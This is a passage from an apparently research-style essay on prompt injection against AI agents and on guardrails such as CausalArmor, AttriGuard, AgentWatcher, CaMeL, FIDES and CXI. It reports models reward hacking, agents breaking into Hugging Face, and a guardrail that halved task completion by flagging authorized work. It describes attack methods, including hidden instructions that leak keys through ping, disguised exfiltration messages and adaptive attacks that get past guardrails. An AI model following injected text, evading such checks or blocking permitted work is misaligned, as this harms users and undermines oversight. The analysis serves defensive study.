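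The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly with the graphical interface. Opus 5 did even better in browsers than on the benchmark in the table, with no successful attacks across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tested eight models as office agents, and every one failed most of the 147 scenarios. That benchmark was published by a security vendor, which had a commercial interest in showing a problem, but the result is still a reason not to treat any single rate as a property of the model.

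Persistence helps attackers, but less than it would if each attempt were independent. Attackers needed 200 attempts to reach a 78.6% success rate on Opus 4.6. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about eight would have been enough. In some scenarios, almost every attempt probably failed.

An attacker who doesn't care whom he robs can do well with a low success rate. If Mallory's message reached 10,000 agents and succeeded 0.2% of the time, about 20 of them would pay him. He would have very little control over any particular user's payment and almost certain control over whether somebody pays him. (The 0.2% comes from a test, and the rate for an ordinary criminal's message could be much lower.)

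Large numbers of failed attacks are also weaker evidence of security than they seem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Willison (2026) notes that 6,000 failed attempts to attack an agent do not guarantee that a more sophisticated method would fail. If future attacks were of the same kind, those failures would put the success rate below about 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence. Willison still advises against deploying agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

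### What approval prompts give the user

A user may be able to stop an agent, deny it a permission or require it to ask before it pays. These powers give her formal control. She has effective control only if she can use them to get the outcome she wants. The tests at Cornell Tech and Yale showed that setting a rule does not guarantee that outcome.

An approval prompt lets the user answer only yes or no. She can stop a payment to Mallory but can't choose a different recipient, and she sees the prompt only if the action triggers one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send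 them out as part of the address that ping looked up, without giving the user a chance to refuse.

When a prompt does appear, it may omit information the user needs. "Pay £200 to account 4471?" shows the exact payment but not that the account number came from a stranger's web page. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel tool that asks for a passport number to book a domestic flight. A user who doesn't know that the number is unnecessary may reasonably agree to share it.

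If the model writes the prompt that the user sees, the attacker may also be able to influence its wording. In a competition run by Gray Swan, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced both, but the results show why a prompt should display the actual tool call and the source of each argument instead of the model's own description.

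The share of prompts that a user accepts is a poor measure of her control. Suppose 98 of 100 proposed payments are fine. A user who reads every prompt and rejects both bad payments accepts 98%, while a user who approves everything without reading accepts 100%. A better measure is the share of bad payments stopped, which is 100% for the first user and 0% for the second. A tester could measure this by mixing known bad payments with ordinary ones.

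More prompts can make users less careful. Wu and colleagues argue that an agent needs too much data during a task for the user to evaluate each request, and they note that permission prompts already tire users on other systems. Asking for every permission in advance doesn't work either, because nobody knows what data a future task will require. In their study, 205 people decided what data an imaginary assistant could share, and many allowed too much or too little.

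Wu and colleagues propose software that learns from a user's earlier decisions and answers on her behalf. Its predictions matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% when it had no record of a person's earlier choices. Such software might give a tired user more effective control than prompts she has stopped reading. But about one prediction in seven was wrong, and the study only covered decisions about sharing data in imaginary scenarios, where mistakes had no consequences for the participants.

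### Tracking and tracing

A user can also have control without approving each action. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects.

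An investigator can test for tracking by changing the user's reasons and seeing whether the agent's action changes too. If Alice returns the goods and the user no longer owes her anything, an agent that tracks the user's reasons will not make the payment. An agent that pays whichever account appears in the latest email is responding to Mallory's reasons instead. An approval prompt won't fix this if the user approves everything.

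Her approval may not satisfy the tracing condition either, because although the log shows that she clicked "yes", she may not have understood that the agent could take an account number from a stranger's email. The operator's engineers may be the only people who did. Whether her carelessness makes her blameworthy is a separate question.

### Operators and providers

The operator usually has the widest range of control. It can remove the payment tool, limit who can receive money or shut the agent down, and ordinary software carries out these choices reliably. But the operator makes these choices in advance and for many users at once, so it rarely determines who receives a particular payment.

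The provider can change how its model behaves in every agent that uses it, but less predictably. It can also add safeguards around the model. According to VentureBeat, when an adaptive attacker made single attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, safeguards reduced the success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%. Anthropic presumably wanted every attack to fail, so the remaining 2.09% shows a limit on the provider's control.

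### Three views of the model

The model's control is harder to assess, because control involves getting the outcome one chooses, and people disagree about whether a model chooses anything.

The choice of model strongly affects whether an attack succeeds, so the model is not a neutral channel for other people's aims. On Gray Swan's tracker, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against one model and 94.3% of the time against another. Another view is that the model is only a channel. If the user wants to pay Alice and Mallory wants the money for himself, the model's output serves one aim or the other. Measuring control in bits fits this view well, because the measure counts only what other parties put in.

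Models also misbehave when nobody is attacking them, which supports a second view, that the model makes its own decisions based on dispositions set by training. Gray Swan's tracker measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without really doing the task. Rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica. Anthropic tests for "self-initiated risky behavior" and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does better than Sonnet 4.6.

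These rates show that models have different dispositions, but not that any of them has control. A model might exploit a loophole only because that is the easiest way to respond in that scenario. An investigator could look for stronger evidence of control by blocking the model's first route to an outcome and seeing whether it finds another. If it reached the same outcome despite many different obstacles, it would have reliable control over that outcome, whether or not it has anything like a human intention. The provider wouldn't have this control just because training produced the disposition, since it may not have wanted the disposition and may be unable to remove it.

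*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes a third view and treats the model as an untrusted component. A prohibited action might result from Mallory's text, an ordinary error or an aim the model acquired in training, and the system should block it in each case. The paper also assumes that the model might attack the software that confines it. A monitor outside the model therefore has to check every security-relevant action against a policy before the action takes place. A breach can happen without an outside attacker, as it did in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

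The third view is the most useful for designing an agent, because the designer doesn't have to decide whether the model has aims of its own. It is less useful for investigating the payment to Mallory, since it leaves out the cause by design. There, the second view fits the evidence better than the first, because an investigator who treats the model as a neutral channel will overlook what its training contributed.

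Distrusting the model also gives more control to whoever writes the policy. The monitor can perfectly enforce a policy that doesn't match what the user meant, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes checking for that match as an open research problem.

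## Can a guardrail tell who drove an action?

Attribution guardrails are an attempt to rely less on written policies. When the agent proposes a security-critical tool call, the guardrail estimates which text the call depended on, and it intervenes if that text came from an outsider. The argument for this has four steps:

1. In normal work, the user's request causes the agent's security-critical actions.
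2. In a hijacked run, outside content causes them.
3. A program can measure the difference by changing the text and seeing what happens to the action.
4. Measuring it therefore separates legitimate actions from hijacked ones, however the attacker words his text.

The main attraction of an attribution guardrail is that the wording of an injected message shouldn't matter. One such message, described by He and colleagues, never tells the agent to ignore anything. It presents sending all of a company's Slack messages to an outside address as a routine step after a new colleague joins. The message got past PromptArmor, a guardrail that uses a language model to remove injected instructions. An attribution guardrail doesn't have to recognize the message as an attack, because it examines what the message made the agent do.

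### CausalArmor

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure influence by removing text. Their guardrail runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file. It removes the user's request from the context window, puts it back, and then does the same with each tool result. For each removal, it calculates how much less likely the proposed call becomes:

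Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Y is the proposed call, C is the context window and X is the removed text. Δ measures how removing X changes the call's probability, on a logarithmic scale. If removing X makes the call 100 times less likely, Δ is about 4.6.

Kim and colleagues expect the user's request to have the highest score in normal work. In a successful attack, they expect its score to fall towards zero while the score of one tool result rises sharply, a pattern they call a dominance shift. CausalArmor flags a tool result S if

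Δ_S / |Y| > Δ_U / |Y| − τ

Δ_U is the score of the user's request, |Y| is the length of the call in tokens, and τ is a margin the operator can set. By default, τ = 0, so the length cancels out and the guardrail flags any tool result that supported the call more than the request did. With a higher τ, it flags more results.

CausalArmor cleans the flagged text instead of blocking the call. A separate model rewrites the tool result, removing instructions and keeping facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the original, since it may contain the attacker's plan. The agent then chooses its action again. When the researchers left the agent's reasoning in place, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

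Many providers do not reveal their models' probabilities, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, calculates the scores. Strictly speaking, the scores show what would have influenced Gemma rather than the agent's own model. Kim and colleagues justify the substitution by reporting that, with scoring models of more than 12 billion parameters, the guardrail stopped nearly all attacks on an agent that ran Gemini 3 Pro.

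They tested that agent on DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker can read the conversation and alter a shop's product database. Attacks succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. Without an attack, CausalArmor reduced the share of tasks completed from 73.6% to 71.0% and made the agent take 38% longer. On AgentDojo, a common benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, the attack success rate with CausalArmor was close to zero.

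The paper also derives an upper bound on the probability that an attack succeeds at some point in a run:

P(success) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps and M is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the user's action once the attack text is gone, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 20 steps and 10 malicious actions, the bound drops below 1% only when β + γ reaches about 10. The derivation assumes the cleaning worked, so it doesn't show that the guardrail will flag the right text.

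CausalArmor removes texts one at a time, so it can miss attacks in which either of two poisoned documents would be enough to cause the action. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could spread an attack across several texts so that each has little influence, but they think this is hard to do in ordinary language. They report good results against instructions split over several turns and suggest scoring groups of texts in future work.

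### AttriGuard

Deleting a tool result removes its facts along with any instructions. AttriGuard, He and colleagues' guardrail, tries to keep the facts and remove only the text's power to command. They define the "control effect" of outside text on a call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

p(c) is the probability of the call given the real tool results. p₀(c) is its probability given an ideal version that still informs the agent but no longer steers it. Nobody can produce that ideal version exactly, and commercial models often hide the probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a yes-or-no test instead:

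1. The agent proposes a call, and the program holds it.
2. A second model rewrites the tool results. It turns structured data into plain sentences and direct address into reported speech, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.
3. The agent's model reads the rewritten results, together with the true record of its earlier actions, and chooses its next action again. Keeping that record fixed prevents harmless differences in planning from building up.
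4. The program looks for the held call among the new ones. If no new call uses the same function, the held call fails. If the function and arguments both match, it passes. If only the function matches, a model acting as judge decides whether the held call still fits the user's task.
5. A call that passes runs as the agent first wrote it. A call that fails returns an empty result and a warning to focus on the user's task.

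In the transfer to Alice, the rewritten lookup still contains her account number, so the agent should propose the same payment again. The rewrite turns Mallory's order to send the money to account 4471 into a statement that some text contains that order, which should be easier for the agent to ignore.

Working only from the rewritten text would make the agent less useful because the rewriting damages useful details. In one test, the agent completed 70.6% of ordinary tasks with AttriGuard and 61.8% when it saw only rewritten results.

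No attack succeeded when He and colleagues first tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo, using four fixed attack templates and four models. They reported an average utility loss of about 3%. The defended agent used about twice as many tokens as an undefended one and took about three times as long. On travel tasks with Llama 3.3, the utility loss was roughly 20%. These tasks could take up to 18 tool calls, and each call has to pass its own replay, so small error rates add up. If each legitimate call had an independent 98% chance of passing, all 18 would pass only about 70% of the time.

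They then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases, with AttriGuard on its stricter setting. These are the results for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Guardrail | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | Replays the step with rewritten tool results | 0% | 6.6% |
| PromptArmor | Has a model remove injected instructions | 0% | 29.5% |
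| PIGuard | Uses a classifier trained on attacks | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| MELON | Checks what the agent would do without the user's request | 0% | 82.0% |

AttriGuard's 6.6% is 4 cases out of 61, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. It is still clearly better than the others, and no more attacks succeeded when the limit was raised to 500 attempts. MELON also tests what an action depends on, yet it did worst, so attribution alone can't explain AttriGuard's advantage, and the details of the test matter a great deal.

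All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent visit the same website. The attacker's program had reduced its text to a hint that more information was available there. An agent looking for information might follow such a hint without being told to, so the agent still made the call after the rewriting removed the commands.

### What AttriGuard leaves out

He and colleagues exclude attacks that succeed through text alone, such as one that makes an agent write a biased review. They also exclude requests in which the user allows text that an attacker can edit to fully determine the harmful action, such as a request to complete a to-do list. These exclusions removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 attack cases.

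They keep cases of partial delegation. If a user asks the agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob when it isn't, the page's author may legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but AttriGuard should still block an email to Carol.

Excluding the to-do list is fair, since no test of causes can show whether an item belongs on it. But the boundary is hard to draw when an attacker supplies a false fact. For example, Mallory's false notice that Alice's firm now uses account 4471 contains no command for the rewriting to weaken. The replayed agent would probably pay 4471 too, and the guardrail would allow the payment. Whether this case is excluded depends on whether asking the agent to look up a number authorizes it to use one from any page it finds.

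### Moving one number from the user to a tool

The claim that the user's request causes legitimate actions is plausible when she types Alice's account number herself, but less clear when the agent has to look the number up. The invented figures below use CausalArmor's formula and assume that a model without the number has a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing its eight digits.

| Payment | Probability with all the text | Without the user's request | Without the tool result | Δ_U | Δ_S |
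|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Alice, and the user typed the number | 0.9 | 1 in 100 million | 0.9 | 18.3 | 0 |
| To Alice, and a lookup returned the number | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1 in 100 million | 3.8 | 18.3 |
| To Mallory, whose message gave the number | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 in 100 million | 0.2 | 17.2 |

At τ = 0, CausalArmor would flag the last two payments. The user's lead over the tool, Δ_U − Δ_S, falls by 32.8 from the first row to the second, although both payments are equally legitimate. It falls by only 2.5 more when the money goes to Mallory.

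Ahad and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way. They built 24 cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a Slack workspace and adding someone to a calendar event. Within each case, they kept the user's permission, the exact call and its intended effect the same, and moved one needed value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. They compared these calls with a call to the same function that the user had not authorized. Kim and colleagues' code was not available, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt Kim's score from the published description and had two models calculate it. A lower score means the call looks more like an attack.

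| Result | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that looked more like an attack when a tool supplied the value | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average change in score from that move | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Average difference between unauthorized and authorized calls | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which the harmless move changed the score more | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Unauthorized calls caught by a threshold that flagged no authorized ones | 25.0% | 37.5% |

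The score measured influence correctly, since the value that moved accounted for over 96% of the change with both models. It also gave some information about the threat, because unauthorized calls scored worse on average. But the harmless change had a larger average effect than the loss of authorization, so no threshold separated authorized from unauthorized calls well. A threshold that flagged no authorized calls missed most of the unauthorized ones, and stricter thresholds also flagged legitimate payments.

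The same pattern appears in benchmark tasks with no attack. Ahad and colleagues examined 29 privileged decisions from 25 such tasks. The user's request had the most influence in 75.0% of the decisions where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 16.7% of those where the agent had to get it from a tool.

### AgentWatcher

A guardrail could find the text that most influenced an action and then judge whether that text should have been allowed to influence it. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this. It averages a model's attention weights to find the three passages that the proposed call drew on most. A second model reads those passages along with the user's task, the call and a list of written rules, and decides whether the passages contain an injection.

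Some of the rules are about authority. One exempts instructions that the user's task needs. Another exempts content from any source the task names, so if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email don't count as an injection. The second exemption is too broad, because asking an agent to read an email doesn't authorize it to follow instructions in it.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, AgentWatcher cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 22% to 1% or less. Task completion without an attack fell from 73% to 71%, and each check took about eight seconds. The rules seem to account for most of the drop in attack success, because the rate was just as low when Wang and colleagues skipped the attention step, which finds the influential passages, and gave the second model the full context. The attention step helped more on some tests with long documents.

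Ahad and colleagues also ran AgentWatcher on their 24 cases. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of the authorized calls and 21 of the unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 24 authorized calls and all 24 unauthorized ones.

This result follows from the design of AgentWatcher, which instructs the second model to report an injection even if the agent has carried out the user's task correctly. AgentWatcher therefore detects attacks in influential text, and such an attack may be present even when the user's request determined the action. The policy is cautious, but it stops the agent from finishing the user's task if a flag cancels the agent's work, as it did in this test. On 200 inputs that contained attacks, turning AgentWatcher on reduced attack success from 16% to 0% and task completion from 60% to 28%. The two-point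 loss that Wang and colleagues report comes from inputs without attacks, so the results don't conflict.

### How AttriGuard can do badly in one test and well in another

Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard's check 240 times on authorized calls and 240 times on unauthorized ones, using the same 24 cases.

| Outcome | Authorized calls | Unauthorized calls |
|---|---|---|
| Passed because the replay produced an identical call | 70 | 138 |
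| Went to the judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 (66%) | 86 (85%) |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judge was stricter with unauthorized calls, but more than half of them never reached it. In those cases, the agent made the same call again after reading the rewritten text, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the attacker's text caused the repeat. Across the whole check, AttriGuard blocked unauthorized calls 10.8 percentage points less often than authorized ones. The 95% interval runs from 36.3 points less often to 14.6 points more often, so the test doesn't show which kind it blocks more.

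The same researchers then let agents run to the end on 14 tasks, with and without AttriGuard. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs (24.3%) without the guardrail and 2 of 70 (2.9%) with it. The interval for this reduction excludes zero, ranging from 4.3 to 42.9 percentage points.

These results are compatible because a blocked call doesn't end the run. In the runs with conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized proposals, and after 12 of those blocks the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. The warning directs the agent back to the user's task, and the agent may then make a better choice. The first test stopped at the check, so it couldn't measure what the agent did after a block. It also used different cases, and its wide interval doesn't rule out a guardrail that blocks noticeably more unauthorized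 calls.

Blocking can also do harm. In the runs with conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked nine proposals that matched the user's authorization, and the authorized outcome was lost in all nine. Overall, that outcome still occurred more often with the guardrail (47 of 70 runs) than without it (38), though the difference could be chance. Where no text conflicted with the request, the guardrail offered little benefit, and the authorized outcome became somewhat less common. Such losses may not show up in task scores. In 13 of the study's 420 runs, the benchmark counted the task as a success even though the authorized action or effect had not been preserved.

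The live runs also revealed a bug. After AttriGuard returned a batch of results that were all empty, the agent's next batch of tool calls could run without the usual check. Of 168 privileged calls in defended runs, 18 went unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorized outcome. Only two defended runs ended in that outcome, so the bug may account for both of AttriGuard's failures. A local patch fixed the bug, and other versions may not have it.

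AttriGuard's perfect score on AgentDojo is also consistent with the audit. In an ordinary benchmark attack, the outside text, the agent's action and the user's authorization all change together, so a guardrail that reacts to any one of these changes can score well. The audit varies them separately, which makes its cases harder and less like a typical attack.

### What 24 constructed cases can show

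A result of 24 out of 24 with two different models is very unlikely to be noise. It is enough to refute the claim that the user's request has the most influence on every legitimate action. A few clear counterexamples disprove that claim, even if researchers constructed them.

We can't estimate from these cases how often a guardrail would wrongly flag a working agent's calls, because nobody drew them at random from real use. Repeating the tests doesn't help, since 240 checks of 24 cases still cover only 24 situations. The live study has the same limit, because it used only 14 tasks and one fixed conflicting text. An attacker who adapted his text might do better than 2.9%. In the study's favor, its result contradicted the researchers' prediction. They expected the user to lose more authorized outcomes with AttriGuard when outside text conflicted with her request than when it agreed, but reported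 the opposite.

### The defenders' reply

He et al. have a good answer to the objection about looked-up values. They claim that outside text supplies facts and arguments for a legitimate action, while the user's request supplies the reason to act, and AttriGuard keeps those facts in the replay. A guardrail that deletes whole tool results can't make this distinction, so the evidence from moving a value to a tool counts mainly against CausalArmor's score.

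Kim and colleagues can reply that a mistaken flag does less harm in CausalArmor because it leads to cleaning instead of a block. If the cleaning keeps Alice's number, the agent can still pay her. Ahad and colleagues' reconstruction of the system triggered cleaning in 18 of 26 ordinary decisions, adding about 2.4 seconds each time. This undermines the claim that CausalArmor intervenes only when it needs to, but it doesn't show that tasks fail. The reconstruction may also differ from the original system. Kim and colleagues recommend using CausalArmor as one layer of defense, alongside limited permissions and user confirmation.

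Both replies leave the question of authority open. He and colleagues acknowledge that attribution becomes less useful as users delegate more, because outside text can then produce the attacker's action with less forceful commands. They say attribution is still correct in these cases but can't verify that the delegated content is genuine. This is a fair defence of the measurement, though it doesn't help the user whose money went to account 4471.

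### What an influence score is evidence of

An influence score is evidence that a particular call depended on a particular text, relative to whatever the guardrail substituted for that text. How strongly the score suggests an attack depends on the task. If the user typed every detail of a payment and a stranger's email has the most influence on it, something is probably wrong. But a high score for a lookup is normal when the agent had to look up the account number.

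The audit illustrates how weak the evidence can be in the second kind of job. At τ = 0, with Llama calculating the scores, the test flagged 36 of 48 unauthorized calls and 30 of 48 authorized ones, so unauthorized calls were only 1.2 times as likely to be flagged as authorized ones. At these rates, if 1% of an agent's proposed payments were unauthorized, a flagged payment would have about a 1.2% chance of being unauthorized.

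A low score does not prove safety either, since two poisoned documents can mask each other and a false fact can survive AttriGuard's rewriting. The score is most useful for directing a further check. If it shows that the account number came from the company directory, the guardrail can check whether the user or operator allowed the directory to supply it. The same check can show that Mallory's email was not allowed to supply the number, but only if someone has recorded which sources may fill in that field.

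## Designs that fix in advance who may decide

If someone specifies in advance which sources may fill in the account field, ordinary software can enforce that rule without anyone having to work out what caused a particular payment. Designs that take this approach differ in what they protect, as a version of the payment to Alice shows. The user asks the agent to look up Alice's account number and pay her £200. The company directory lists her account as 2208, but the lookup also returns a message from Mallory claiming that Alice now uses account 4471.

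### CaMeL

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, settles the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe in *The LLMbda Calculus*. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads the data but can only return values. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a restricted interpreter runs it. For Alice, the program might be:

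```
entry = look_up("Alice")
account = quarantined_model("Find Alice's account number", entry)
send_money(to=account, amount=200)
```

Mallory's message can't add a fourth line or swap in another tool, because the program already exists when the message arrives. The message might still cause the quarantined model to return 4471. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each sensitive call.

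*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measures how much these parts contribute against attacks that get an agent to extract false values from data. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time when CaMeL separated the two models but tracked nothing. Adding tracking with ordinary policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%, while a strict setting that also tracked implicit flows lowered it to zero.

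Whether Alice gets paid depends on the policy. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's policy for the payment tool in AgentDojo requires the recipient to come from the user alone. That rule blocks the payment to Mallory, but also the one to Alice, because the user never typed her number. ROPE, another defence, has a rule that suits this request better. It allows sensitive values to come from the user, an explicitly authorized source or an authoritative user record (*Evolution Under Fire*, 2026). The directory could qualify, but only if the program can tell the directory entry from the message. If the quarantined model reads both as one piece of text, 2208 and 4471 have the same origin.

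Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan in advance is usually enough. In the other 47, the plan could already do what the attacker wants. With policy checks off and one of the models tested, CaMeL resisted 138 of 141 attacks of this harder kind. With the checks on, it resisted every attack, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as without them. (Some attacked runs never finished, and the security figures leave them out.)

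The fixed plan gave no protection in one task, which required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The privileged model wrote a loop that ran whichever tools the file named, so whoever wrote the file controlled the plan.

The tracking can also miss leaks. In a simplified version of an example from Garby and colleagues, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. If the program then emails a stranger whenever the variable is "rich", the email reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that it prevents this kind of leak. Their agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off.

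CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. The privileged model must write code to read a tool's output before it has seen any of that output, so, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes, someone has to document the output format of every tool. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or adjust prompts.

### FIDES

Microsoft researchers present FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), FIDES also keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. But it lets the model plan one step at a time. Each message has a label, and the fields of a tool's result can have their own. When part of a result is less trusted than the conversation so far, the program stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. This keeps the conversation trusted and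 avoids the label creep of simpler systems.

Suppose the operator has labelled the directory's account field as trusted and any free text as untrusted. The planner receives the number 2208, but gets a variable name such as "lookup_0.message" in place of Mallory's words, so it pays Alice. If the only account number were in a stranger's email, the planner could still put the variable holding that text in the recipient field without reading it. The program would look up the variable's value and label, then refuse the call because the label is untrusted. FIDES can also set different rules for different arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing its text to come from a web search.

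Sometimes the planner needs a fact from text hidden from it, such as whether a supplier's page lists an order as shipped. A quarantined model can read the page and answer, and the program can restrict the answer to yes or no. The label then records the answer's type as well as its source, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. The supplier's page can then determine whether the agent makes the payment, but it can't change who receives it.

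FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when given suitable policies. With policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. Without policy checks, some attacks succeeded, and FIDES's extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with the basic planner. GPT-4o and o1 are now old, so these differences may not be the same with newer models.

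FIDES doesn't aim for full noninterference because its designers consider it too restrictive. Someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may therefore learn a little about secret data. Garby and colleagues argue that deliberate exceptions like this are hard to audit, because an investigator can't tell from one run whether a release was intended or a leak.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

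A payment can have the right recipient and amount and still lack authority, for instance because the agent has already made it once. Santos-Grueiro (2026) addresses this in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*. His system, CXI, checks three kinds of authority before a call runs:

| Authority | What CXI checks | In the payment to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Whether the source may fill this field | The directory may supply the account number, and Mallory's message may not |
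| Effect | Whether the tool will do exactly what a trusted validator approved | The tool moves £200 to account 2208 and does nothing else |
| Invocation | Whether this call may happen now | The agent may pay once, and a message telling it to "try again" can't trigger a second payment |

All three must refer to the same record of the action, so any change after the checks invalidates them. Checking the effect matters most for code changes and shell commands, where a few words can have large effects.

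Outside data can enter a protected field only through a "typed release", in which trusted code checks the value and clears it for that field alone. The code could confirm that 2208 is the number in Alice's directory entry and clear it as the recipient's account, but that wouldn't clear it as the amount. Mallory's words may still appear in a field that only holds text, such as a payment reference. If another agent reads the reference later, CXI treats the words as untrusted again.

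CXI also counts influence that doesn't involve copied text. If Mallory's message led the model to choose the payment tool, the choice is untrusted even though the tool's name came from an official list. In open models, the program can block such influence by setting the attention scores between a protected field and untrusted tokens to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights exactly zero. The simplest version blocks only the original untrusted words, so influence can still pass through text the model wrote after reading them. Stricter versions block some of that text too. When a commercial provider hides the model's internals, one component reads the outside text, and the components that fill protected fields receive only trusted information and cleared values.

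Santos-Grueiro ran 720 AgentDojo episodes across six defence conditions and recorded 199 safe task completions. The implied 28% combines all six conditions, so it isn't CXI's own completion rate. In the conditions that checked exact effects, the gate admitted 204 actions, and he observed no actions that ran without the required authority.

He also ran 400 episodes in which an agent worked on code repositories. The agent safely completed 231 (58%), again with no observed escapes. In another 73, the program could not parse the model's output, and in 61 the proposed change was not authorized. In the remaining 35, the action was authorized and ran but didn't complete the task.

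In one set of adversarial tests, models proposed an unauthorized value for a protected field in 196 of 300 cases, which the gate had to block. But an escape is defined as a violation of the policy, and Santos-Grueiro wrote the policies himself. If a policy wrongly allowed a payment to Mallory, that payment would not count as an escape.

### When the plan has to change

AgentDojo reveals little about how much less useful an agent becomes when its plan is fixed, because only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, according to Xiang and colleagues. They describe a user who asks for a chart of last week's sales. The plan calls a billing service at an address that no longer exists, and the call returns an error. A useful agent would find the new address and continue, while an agent with a fixed plan might repeat the failed call forever. Debugging is even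 harder with a fixed plan, since each test result determines which file the agent should open next.

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent for such work. It lets one agent act on short hints that another agent draws from untrusted text. In their coding tests, the Explore Agent reads a bug report that may contain an attack, and the Safe Agent changes the code without seeing the report. The Explore Agent writes a hint before each step, based on what the Safe Agent has done so far. The system truncates or blocks long hints and runs an injection detector on each one. A false account number would still fit in a hint, so Twin Agent also needs a rule about where account numbers may come from.

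### Should a model make security decisions?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, later revised) gives three reasons to distrust the model: persistent attackers keep finding ways around defences that rely on it, security engineers know how to build safe systems from unreliable parts, and software outside the model can check every security-relevant action against an explicit policy. The paper accepts that a well-behaved model helps, but argues that security shouldn't depend on it alone.

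The paper draws on eleven real attacks on products including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and DeepSeek. It links all eleven to failures to control where information could flow, and about half to excessive permissions. The attacks are good evidence that these products lacked basic protections. But the authors chose the cases and analysed them afterwards, when they could see which rules would have helped, so the cases don't show that anyone could have written those rules beforehand without blocking useful work.

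The weakest premise is the one about an explicit policy, because the policy may not match what the user meant. The paper proposes translating instructions into formal rules and verifying the match, but it says any automatic check would be probabilistic. An uncertain judgment is therefore still needed, but it happens earlier. This is an improvement if the judgment is made before the agent reads hostile text, because the attacker can't influence it and someone can inspect the resulting rule. The advantage shrinks if the rule has to change during the task.

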